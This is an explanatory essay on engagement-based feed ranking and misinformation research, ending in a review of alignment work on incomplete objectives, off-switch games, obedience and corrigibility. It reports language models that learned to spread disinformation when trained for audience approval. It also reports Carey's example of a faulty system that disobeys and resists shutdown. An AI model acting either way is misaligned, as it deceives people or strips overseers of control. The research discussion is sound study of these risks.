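| Replies as a share of replies, retweets and quotes | 46.4% | 33.0% |
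| Replies | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Retweets | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Likes | 8.0 | 8.1 |

These counts are observed rather than simulated, and they agree with an older result that Fernández and colleagues report. Shao and colleagues tracked 400,000 articles on Twitter in 2016 and 2017 and found that content from low-credibility sources spread through original posts and retweets but rarely through replies.

X's additive score lets likes and retweets make up for missing replies at a fixed rate, a property Li and Gao call *engagement fungibility*. They prove that any scoring rule with a fixed rate between one-click and written reactions ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. A platform that wants likes to count only when a post also gets written reactions therefore cannot do this by adjusting the weights and needs a different kind of formula.

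### The threshold gate

The formula that Li and Gao recommend multiplies the usual score by a gate:

S = S_add × σ((S_slow − θ) / c)

S_add is the ordinary weighted sum, and S_slow is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. The platform chooses the threshold θ and the number c, which sets how abruptly the gate opens. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A post far below the threshold loses nearly all its score, one at the threshold keeps half, and one far above it keeps nearly all.

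Posts A and B from the first section show the effect. Under the 2023 weights, A scored 0.470, of which 0.270 came from replies, and B scored 0.465, of which 0.405 came from replies. Take θ = 0.35 and c = 0.05, values chosen to suit these small numbers:

Post A: 0.470 × σ(−1.6) = 0.470 × 0.168 = **0.079**

Post B: 0.465 × σ(1.1) = 0.465 × 0.750 = **0.349**

B now ranks well ahead, although no weight has changed.

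Outsiders cannot change X's ranking formula, so Li and Gao built a simulation. They trained a neural network on the election posts to predict four reactions from 18 facts about the author, the post and the time of posting. The simulation turned each score into an amount of exposure, then drew random reactions. Li and Gao adjusted its settings so that the number of replies matched the real data. They ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through each formula 100 times, changing only the formula.

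The "credibility gap" is the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts, and a rule "narrows" the gap if it lowers this number. Low-credibility posts had less exposure to begin with, so a rule that narrows the gap pushes them further behind, and one that widens it lets them catch up.

In a simulation where a typical post received about 100 exposures, the gate narrowed the gap by about 38 exposures per post. Halving the weight on replies widened it by 1.5. Li and Gao then tried 2,083 other sets of weights, and 74.3% of them widened the gap. Only 1.0% achieved even half of the gate's reduction. The best set put all the weight on quotes, which would completely change X's feed. Sets that roughly kept the present order of posts achieved at most 24.3% of the gate's reduction. The weights that X published in August 2026 produced no statistically significant change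 in the gap.

The benefit looks smaller as a share of what people see. With total exposure held fixed, the gate reduced the share going to low-credibility posts by a relative 5.0% at θ = 1 and about 8% at θ = 2, and raising θ further made little difference. The share going to high-credibility posts rose by a relative 6.4% at θ = 2. Together, the two figures for θ = 2 imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% to 41%, in a sample split evenly between the two kinds of post. The top tenth of posts stayed the same because the gate mainly reorders the middle of the ranking, so a reader who looks only at the highest-scoring posts might notice no difference.

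The results also fit Li and Gao's explanation less well than they suggest. If the problem is that likes and retweets stand in for replies, ignoring likes and retweets should remove most of it, but when they tried this, it achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect. They also built a placebo gate that tests for predicted likes and retweets instead of replies and quotes. The placebo reduced the gap by 12 fewer exposures than the real gate, but still had about two thirds of its effect. High-credibility posts draw more engagement overall, so any steep threshold is likely to favour them. However, Li and Gao show that their gate demotes a post further the more its score depends on one-click reactions, and that the placebo does the opposite. The mixture of reactions therefore matters, but it probably accounts for the smaller part of the result.

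Replies are also a doubtful sign of thought. Epstein and colleagues found that X users replied to posts whether or not the posts matched their values, and X's former head of product called the reply predictor the largest source of ragebait. A gate that requires predicted replies could therefore let ragebait through. In the election data, angry or disgusted language was more strongly associated with retweets than with replies, which is some reassurance, but the difference was tiny.

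The gate also doesn't pick out false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 labelled posts without seeing how credible the sources were, and the gate demoted misleading posts slightly less than the others. They repeated the check with 851 posts that carried Community Notes, the crowd-written fact-checks on X, and got the same result. Predicted reactions contain little information about whether a claim is true. Adding a text classifier helped only when it had a small influence on the score; at full strength it undid the gate's original effect. Li and Gao therefore don't present the gate as a misinformation detector.

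Li and Gao's simulation also kept the network fixed, whereas X retrains its ranker on users' reactions to what it shows them. Their figures describe the immediate effect of a new formula, and the long-run effect could be larger or smaller.

### Amplified compared with what?

X publishes each post's impressions, the number of times people have seen it. Among 18,884 labelled original posts, Li and Gao found that the average low-credibility post had 0.334 times as many impressions as the average high-credibility one. X's formula may therefore give unreliable sources an advantage even though their posts are seen less often than posts linking to mainstream news.

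The two statements are compatible because they use different comparisons. *Amplification* is the extra exposure an item gets from a ranking rule compared with a named baseline, such as another formula or a chronological feed. Compared with the gated formula, the additive score amplifies low-credibility posts by up to about 9%. The comparison with high-credibility posts doesn't measure amplification, because it mixes the effect of the formula with every other difference between a newspaper and an obscure website, including how many followers each starts with.

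Holding some of those differences constant can reverse the result. Corsi, in *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content* (2024), compared posts with similar engagement from accounts with similar follower counts. In that comparison, low-credibility posts got more impressions than the rest, mostly because of high-engagement posts by large accounts. Neither Corsi nor Li and Gao made a mistake, because they answered different questions. A headline about "amplified misinformation" could be based on either study.

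The effect of ranking is also hard to separate from users' preferences, because a recommender learns from what people like. If a man who enjoys conspiracy theories sees a lot of them, the ranking may have added nothing to what he would have found for himself. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of this problem by comparing ranked and chronological feeds for the same person at the same moment, using feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from Twitter users in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more from ranking than others did. But accounts also gained if they posted agitating material or if Elon Musk replied to them or retweeted them, and the right-leaning advantage disappeared after adjusting for these factors and verification status. Efstratiou and colleagues present this as a description of what users saw and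 do not claim to have isolated the algorithm's effect from users' preferences.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Experiments can provide better evidence because they assign feeds at random. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 presidential election. These users spent much less time on the platforms but saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both, the opposite of what critics of engagement ranking would predict. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

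The likely reason is that Facebook did not rank by engagement alone. Meta's algorithm also demotes certain sources, according to a summary by the science journalist Kai Kupferschmidt reproduced in The Verge Today's *Facebook political views news feed algorithm studies*. A chronological feed removes both the engagement predictions and the demotions, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. It does not show how engagement ranking without demotions would have affected untrustworthy content. Facebook's ranked feed also contained more uncivil posts than the chronological one, which is consistent with engagement predictions favouring uncivil content while demotions held back untrustworthy content.

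The demotions were unusually strong at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its news feed, known as "break glass" measures, to restrain false claims of voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so the ranked feed used for comparison changed partway through. Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might give different results, but had not reported these changes. Using a separate dataset of Facebook links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the period from election day to March.

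The emergency changes probably explain part of the original result but not all of it. The ranked feed had 0.591 times the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed. If the changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, then without them it would have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 times the chronological feed's, still 22% lower. The fall began only when the experiment was almost half over, so the correction should if anything be smaller. This calculation is rough, because Guess and colleagues counted every post by a user with two or more reports as untrustworthy, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated news sites. A surge of false election stories could also have hidden a larger effect of the changes. But to account for the whole difference, the changes would have had to cut the share by about 41% throughout.

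The journal *Science* published the letter from Bagchi and colleagues with an editorial that alerted readers to the problem. Its editors did not think a correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* more broadly criticizes all the studies that academics carried out with Meta, none of which explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It argues that researchers who rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories produce findings that nobody else can replicate.

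Bagchi and colleagues also concluded that, if the ranking changes worked, a platform can reduce the reach of unreliable sources when it wants to. They cited Facebook employees who said that the company withdrew the emergency measures to protect its growth. If the employees are right, the company had a conflict of interest, and better evidence about what users value would not have changed its decision.

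Other experiments in the same collaboration show how untrustworthy content gets into people's feeds. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). These users saw less news from untrustworthy sources, which fits the idea that such sources depend on one-click sharing. They also saw far less political news of any kind, so the effect was not limited to untrustworthy sources. In another experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers showed people fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. This also reduced what they saw from repeat posters of misinformation. Much of this material evidently came through people's own connections, and a chronological feed delivers everything those connections post.

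Most users saw little false content. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, used data on every active adult user in the United States and found that average exposure was low, and that exposure was highly concentrated among a few people. Large absolute numbers can obscure how low average exposure is. The University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* cites Facebook's statement that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Those posts made up about one in 25,000 of the items Americans saw in their news feeds. However, averages are a poor measure of exposure among the few people who see a lot of false content.

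Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also ran an experiment that removed posts from untrustworthy sources, and it had no effect on attitudes. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) gives reasons for caution. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, on a platform that Meta had already cleaned up, and 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees. The result shows that removing slightly more untrustworthy content has little effect, but it does not show that such content is harmless.

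How far false content spreads is a separate question from whether people believe it. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge or attitudes after three months, even though the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans and found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. Both results are compatible with the view that a recommender should not give unreliable sources extra exposure, but the case for urgency is weaker than early warnings suggested.

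### X in 2023

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without help from the platform. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. A browser extension recorded what some of them saw. Posts by news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the ranked one. After adjusting for differences between users, these posts were 58.1% less common in the ranked feed. Posts by political activists were 27.4% more common in the ranked feed, and entertainment was also more common.

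Twitter's feed had shown a similar pattern that February. In the data that Efstratiou and colleagues analysed, six of the ten accounts that reached the most people through the chronological feed belonged to news organisations, including the *New York Times*, CNN and Fox News. None of those six was in the top ten for the ranked feed, which included several partisan commentators.

Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, neither of which establishes whether a post is false. But X's ranking took readers away from the sources that employ people to check facts, which makes Facebook's result a poor guide to X. Although both companies ranked by engagement, their other practices differed.

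The experiment also casts doubt on the chronological feed as a baseline. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. People who switched the other way did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after the switch. Among people who had switched to the ranked feed, the chronological feed came to contain 28% more posts by conservative activists than it did among people who had never switched.

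A chronological feed may partly preserve the choices of an earlier ranking. The Facebook users whom Guess and colleagues moved to a chronological feed had been using a ranked one, and may have found some of their untrustworthy sources through it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of turning ranking off, but not what people would see if Facebook had never ranked their feeds.

The asymmetry could have another cause. The 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed beforehand had deliberately chosen it over X's default, so they may respond differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the result did not change, but they could not adjust for unrecorded traits such as a wish for control.

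### YouTube and what viewers would have watched anyway

Research on YouTube has gone furthest in separating the effect of recommendations from that of user demand. Early audits followed chains of recommended channels and mapped the routes from mainstream commentary to the far right. These maps show where recommendations could take users, but not how many users go there or whether they would have gone without the recommendations.

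Researchers later used pairs of automated accounts, which Efstratiou and colleagues call counterfactual bots. One bot watches what a particular real user watched and the other follows YouTube's recommendations, so any difference in what they watch comes from the recommendations, not the person's tastes. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) found that bots following the recommendations watched less partisan material on average than bots copying real people. The difference was greatest for people who watched a lot of partisan material.

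Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites this line of research as evidence that viewers' own demand drives the consumption of extreme content. It also cites a more recent study in which only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube pushes the average viewer towards extremes.

These audits are weaker evidence about falsehood, because they mostly measured how partisan or extreme a channel was, and a false health claim need not be either. A low percentage across all recommendations can also hide a high percentage for a small group of users. The bots copy the viewing histories of people who had been receiving recommendations for years, so earlier recommendations may have created some of what the method counts as demand. New audits are harder to carry out because YouTube has closed the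 data access that many older audits relied on.

### What ranking teaches people to post

None of these experiments could detect a change in what people write. Suppose ranking leads people to exaggerate, and misleading posts rise from 1% to 2% of everything on a platform. If a researcher then moved a thousand users to a chronological feed, their posts would come from the same pool as those shown to users on the ranked feed. Both groups would see about twice as much misleading material as before, so the researcher would find no difference between them. Milli and colleagues raised this objection to the Facebook study. Economists would call the undetected change a general equilibrium effect, because it appears only when everybody adjusts to the new conditions.

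Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that the central problem is how engagement ranking changes what people post. On this view, ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn from the rewards, and over time the supply changes for everyone, including those who never use a ranked feed. That would explain how ranking could have small effects on individual readers yet seriously damage what is available for them to read. Munger, a political scientist who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, goes further, arguing that the audience's effect on producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

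Both are arguments rather than measurements. The reward is fairly well documented, at least on Twitter, where Efstratiou and colleagues found that agitating accounts gained visibility. They also noted that the company later began paying posters, which gives people a financial reason to seek reach. Researchers have not shown on a live platform how much posters respond, or whether they become less truthful or merely louder. To find out, a platform would have to vary the ranking for whole communities, or vary the reach of randomly chosen posters, and then watch what they write next.

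Researchers can study this response directly by training a language model on an audience's reactions and comparing its writing before and after. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this with models that competed for customers, votes and social media engagement. The models became better at winning over their audiences but also produced more disinformation, even when instructed to stay truthful. The pressure towards falsehood came entirely from training them to please an audience, since nobody had asked them to deceive. The audiences were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how far real readers would have rewarded the same posts.

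## When a system should ask or obey instead of acting on its own estimate

El and Zou's models became less truthful because their training rewarded approval alone. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied incomplete objectives like this one and proved that, under certain conditions, a system that pursues one for long enough leaves people worse off than they were at the start. One of their remedies is to keep revising the objective, which works only if the system accepts revision. Other researchers have therefore asked when a system built to help someone has a reason to let that person decide.

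### What an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes that people care about. More of each is better, but a constraint limits how much of them all there can be at once. The designers give the system an objective that includes only some of the attributes. As the system increases those, it eventually has to take resources from the others.

Their illustration is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents the limits of people's attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The feed starts out high on diversity and well-being, as a chronological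 feed might.

The following values fit that description and give round numbers:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Pursuing the incomplete objective at first raises overall utility from 16 to 20. After that, the objective keeps rising while utility falls below its starting value. A company that tracked only its objective would miss this decline.

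The final loss is small here because the table assumes that no attribute can fall below zero. The theorem covers cases where the loss has no such limit, under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people, which is typical when each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit or requires giving up more of the others. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, every fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually causes harm without limit, whichever attributes the designers chose and however the system optimises.

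Real feeds may not meet the second condition for individual users. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people stop opening the app once it makes them worse off, which limits their losses. This limit does not apply to the well-being of a wider community, because people who quit a platform still live among those who use it.

One remedy is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is hard when the designers don't know what they have omitted. The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because a system could destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone intervened. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only in return for a gain in the objective.

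If the system is efficient, its designers can choose the attributes on which extra resources would currently do the most good. At the start of the example, a little more attention would raise revenue or engagement quality seven times as much as diversity or well-being, so the designers were right to choose the first two. At the balanced stage, it would raise all four equally, and the designers should stop. The method works as long as people revise the objective often enough to keep up with the changes the system makes to the world.

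The designers also have to know the levels of the omitted attributes, and they may have omitted well-being because they could not measure it. X has changed its weights several times, but the theorem gives no reason to expect such changes to help unless somebody can tell which attribute has become scarce.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a system would let a person switch it off. The system is considering an action worth U to the person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the system off. The system's only goal is to benefit the person.

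Suppose the person knows U, the action's value to them, and allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting for their decision then yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than acting immediately or shutting down. It is strictly better whenever the system gives some probability to both possibilities, even if it is highly confident that the action is good. Waiting helps because the person's decision supplies information that the system lacks. If the off switch worked at random, the system would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

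A similar choice arises for each post in a feed. Suppose a post is worth +1 to the user with probability 0.7 and −2 otherwise. Showing it yields 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average, and withholding it yields 0. If the system asks a truthful user and follows the answer, the user sees the post only when it is good, which yields 0.7 on average, minus any loss from asking. Asking therefore yields up to 0.6 more than showing the post without asking.

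The benefit depends on how sure the system is, and on how often the user is right:

| System's probability that the post is good | Show it | Follow a truthful answer | Follow an answer that is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.70 | 0.10 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

If the user is truthful and asking has no downside, asking always has some value. The gain is largest at a probability of two thirds, where showing and withholding are equally good, and shrinks towards zero as the system becomes certain either way.

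Now suppose the true probability is 0.7 but the system estimates 0.98. By its own calculation, asking would add only 0.04. If the time and annoyance of a question reduce the user's payoff by 0.1, the system does not ask. It shows the post and the user gets 0.1 on average, when asking would have given 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The user therefore loses 0.5 per post because the system is overconfident. The overconfidence also persists, because a system that doesn't ask never collects the answers that could correct it.

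### People who answer wrongly

If the user's answers are wrong 20% of the time, asking about the original post yields 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.44 before any deduction for asking, which is still much better than showing the post without asking. But once the system's probability that the post is good reaches 0.9, following the user's answer is slightly worse than showing the post, even with no deduction for asking. The value lost when the user wrongly rejects good posts then exceeds the harm avoided when the user rejects bad ones. At this error rate, obeying the user helps only when the probability is between one third and eight ninths.

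Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a system completely certain of an action's utility to a person has reason to defer to that person only if the person is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

For people who make occasional mistakes, mostly about things that matter little, they derived a formula. Let μ be the system's average estimate of U and σ² its variance, which measures uncertainty, and assume a bell-shaped belief. The incentive to wait is

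Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the system's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person overruling in response to real differences in value, and it grows with the system's uncertainty. The second term is the value that would be lost if the person overruled at random. The system should defer when Δ is positive.

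Which posts a user misjudges can matter more than how many. Suppose a deceived user correctly approves every good post but also approves every harmful one. The user is wrong 30% of the time, and asking yields 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, the same as showing the post without asking, so asking is the worse choice if it burdens the user at all. If the same 30% of errors were spread randomly across posts, asking would yield 0.31. The off-switch argument therefore doesn't support asking people about the posts that deceive them.

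*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction for language-model assistants. Under the best rule, the system hands a decision to an expert when the expert is likely to do better, which is not always when the system is least certain. A feed's estimates might be very uncertain both about whether a medical claim is true and about whether a reader is in the mood for football, but the reader is well placed to judge only the second.

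Too much uncertainty also makes a system less useful, so designers cannot fix overconfidence by making it doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the uncertainty in a simulated system and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. With more uncertainty, it became more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for a feed that picks from about 1,500 candidates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a system can be too certain to accept correction or too uncertain to be useful.

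### What a question costs

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that once communication carries any penalty, however small, a system with no uncertainty about a person's preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. Because the system is already sure of the answer, asking would only waste time.

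They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a system learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. A system that kept only its single best estimate of those preferences never deferred. Three versions that tracked their uncertainty, with varying precision, sometimes did. X's ranker is closer to the single-estimate system. It estimates the probabilities of reactions such as likes, and its final score doesn't measure how sure the system is that the post will benefit the reader.

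*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model assistants a rule for deciding when to ask the user a question. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household-planning task, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. Another language model simulated the users, so the burden of being interrupted was assumed rather than measured in people.

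In a second task, users could easily correct a bad answer after receiving it. Under the rule, asking a question then often had no benefit over acting and being corrected. Many decisions in a feed are similar. A user can swipe away an unwanted recipe, and the system learns something from the swipe. Asking first is more useful when a correction would come too late, for instance after somebody has acted on a false health claim.

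### When obedience costs something

A system can ask a question and still overrule the answer. In the post example, suppose the system's probability is 0.9 and a user who errs 20% of the time says no. The probability falls only to 0.69, so showing the post is still the better choice by the system's estimate. A system that treats the answer as evidence would therefore show the post, while a deferential one would withhold it.

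*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what is lost when a system obeys orders. In its model, a person gives an order at each step, and the system decides whether to follow it. The system's goal is to bring about the outcome the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Each option has measurable features, and the person's values are weights on those features. The system tries to infer these weights from past orders.

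"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines *obedience* as the probability that the system follows an order, and *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it gains on average compared with always obeying. A system that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero, and a system can do better than the person's orders only by sometimes refusing them.

With a correct model of the person, the best possible system is fully obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, the system cannot improve on her orders. If she sometimes does, the system can still learn her values from her orders over time and then recognise her mistakes. In the post example, obeying a user who is wrong 20% of the time yields 0.44. A system that could identify exactly which posts were good for her would yield 0.7, so the largest possible autonomy advantage is 0.26 per post.

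In simulations with ten options and ten features at each step, the system's advantage grew as it learned, while it obeyed less often. When people made more errors, the eventual advantage was larger but took longer to develop, because the system learns less from noisy orders.

How obedient a system is depends partly on how it estimates the person's values. The best method in theory combines the person's orders with prior assumptions about what people tend to want. A simpler method, maximum likelihood, picks the values that make the observed orders most probable. Milli and colleagues proved that a system using maximum likelihood follows the person's first order whenever any other system that estimates values from orders would. It also chooses the same actions if its designers misjudge how error-prone the person is, while a system using the theoretically best method might not. Designers who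 doubt their model of the person therefore have a reason to prefer maximum likelihood.

### What the model of the user leaves out

These advantages assume that the system's list of features includes everything the person cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a system with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A system with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the full autonomy advantage.

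Suppose a reader cares about accuracy, but the system models her preferences using only topic and liveliness. She has mostly chosen lively posts in the past, but now she orders a dry correction instead of a lively hoax on the same topic. The system can explain this order only as a mistake, so it shows her the hoax. If the model included accuracy, the system could explain the order correctly. Adding an irrelevant feature, such as background colour, gives the system another way to explain any order, so it dismisses fewer of them as mistakes. It then learns from further orders that colour does not matter.

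Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. That advice is hard to apply to false content. Li and Gao found that predicted reactions contain little information about whether a claim is true, so a ranker built on those predictions lacks the feature needed to explain why someone rejected a hoax.

A system can sometimes detect that its model is missing a feature. In the test that Milli and colleagues propose, the system obeys an initial set of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model can account for each one individually. If the model often fails, the system stays obedient permanently. In the simulation, this protected people when features were missing and did little harm when none were.

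Carey (2017) replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a system can pass the test when it should fail. His example is a system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. The person always chooses the good action, so the system predicts her choices perfectly, ends the trial period and performs the bad action from then on. A feed that treated an honest news report and a fabricated copy as the same item could make this mistake, because every approval of the report would count as approval of the copy.

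Wrong assumptions about which options a person considered are also dangerous. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger bag concludes that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts. A recommender makes the same error if it assumes that a reader who tapped the first post had looked at the next nine.

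Freedman and colleagues tested several such errors in small grid worlds. When the robot assumed that the person had fewer options than she really had, it tended to become overconfident. When it assumed she had more, it tended to become underconfident, at least if the real and assumed sets both contained the best option. The typical error did not change the robot's behaviour. The worst kind arose when the best option was unavailable to the person and her choice was the worst of the options the robot thought she had. The robot then learned the opposite of what she wanted, and the losses were sometimes very large.

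In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk on this research, Dragan (2023) said that an almost correct model of human behaviour can still produce catastrophic errors in the inferred values if it is wrong in a critical place. She added that a better model does guarantee better inferences under a condition that restricts how the probability of a person's behaviour can vary with their values. She thought that real behaviour probably comes close to meeting this condition but falls slightly short.

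### Confidence and correction

A system that defers because it is uncertain will defer less as it becomes more confident. This is harmless if the confidence is justified, since the system then needs less correction. The objection is that people most need to correct a system when it is confident and wrong, which is when it is least likely to defer.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which correction is impossible. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. The person wants shape A, for which the only sensible next move is to place a block at the side. For shape B, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The robot assumes that the person moves as if working alone, so a builder of B would choose the side half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for A, then after seeing a block at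 the side it becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is 0.3, this comes to only 0.46, so the robot builds B. A block on top would have been even stronger evidence for B. If the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person cannot stop it from finishing that shape.

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is to have the robot interpret the person's moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top to remove any doubt, so someone who places it at the side must want A. They proved that this resolves the uncertainty in one step for a certain class of tasks, and tested it in a block-building simulation.

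A feed usually has more chances to learn. Suppose a streaming service assigns a 70% probability to a viewer liking documentaries and crime series equally, and 30% to her wanting only documentaries, which is the truth. After she picks one documentary, the 30% rises to 46%, and after a second it reaches 63%. Further choices correct this kind of misplaced confidence as long as the service initially gave the truth some probability.

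If a system assigns the truth a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. Carey shows how this can make an off switch ineffective. In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the person knows which. In 10% of cases a programming error reverses a sign, so the system computes the bad outcome as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever strategy the person uses.

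An off switch does not help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty system calculates that shutting down would forfeit 54. This case falls outside the theorems of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues, which assume that the system reasons from a correct model. Carey argues that designers most need an off switch when this assumption fails.

Carey therefore recommends a small, separately checked piece of code that carries out a shutdown order whatever the rest of the system computes. With such an override, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. X's muted-word filter works on a similar principle. But Carey also found that the problem returns if the system can avoid situations where the override applies. The filter has a comparable weakness,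 because the ranker can still give a high score to a post in which the muted word is misspelled.

### Preferences that do not fit on one scale

So far we have assumed that a person could, in principle, rank all the options. Benavoli and colleagues argue that people often cannot, and that forcing them to choose makes them look less rational than they are.

Suppose a reader values both information and entertainment. Post C scores 9 for information and 3 for entertainment, and Post D scores 4 and 8. If she gives information a weight of w and entertainment a weight of 1 − w, C is worth 3 + 6w and D is worth 8 − 4w, so she prefers C when w is above 0.5. If w drifts between 0.4 and 0.6 from day to day, her choice will keep changing. These changes are not errors, because neither post is better in both respects, but a system that assumes a single fixed scale will record them as mistakes.

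A system that is certain of someone's preferences never defers to a person who seems to make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are not comparable, and having the system learn several scales at once. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never clearly worse than acting alone, whether or not the system is uncertain. They criticise the usual way of training language models on human preferences because it makes people pick a winner from every pair. Offering only thumbs up or thumbs down is similarly crude.

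The proposal has a narrower effect than its criticism of current methods might suggest. Even with several scales, a system that is certain has no reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes, so deference to ordinary people still depends on the system's uncertainty. Allowing incomparable options also leaves some decisions open, because the system in the formal model takes no action when neither option is better, whereas a feed has to put something at the top.

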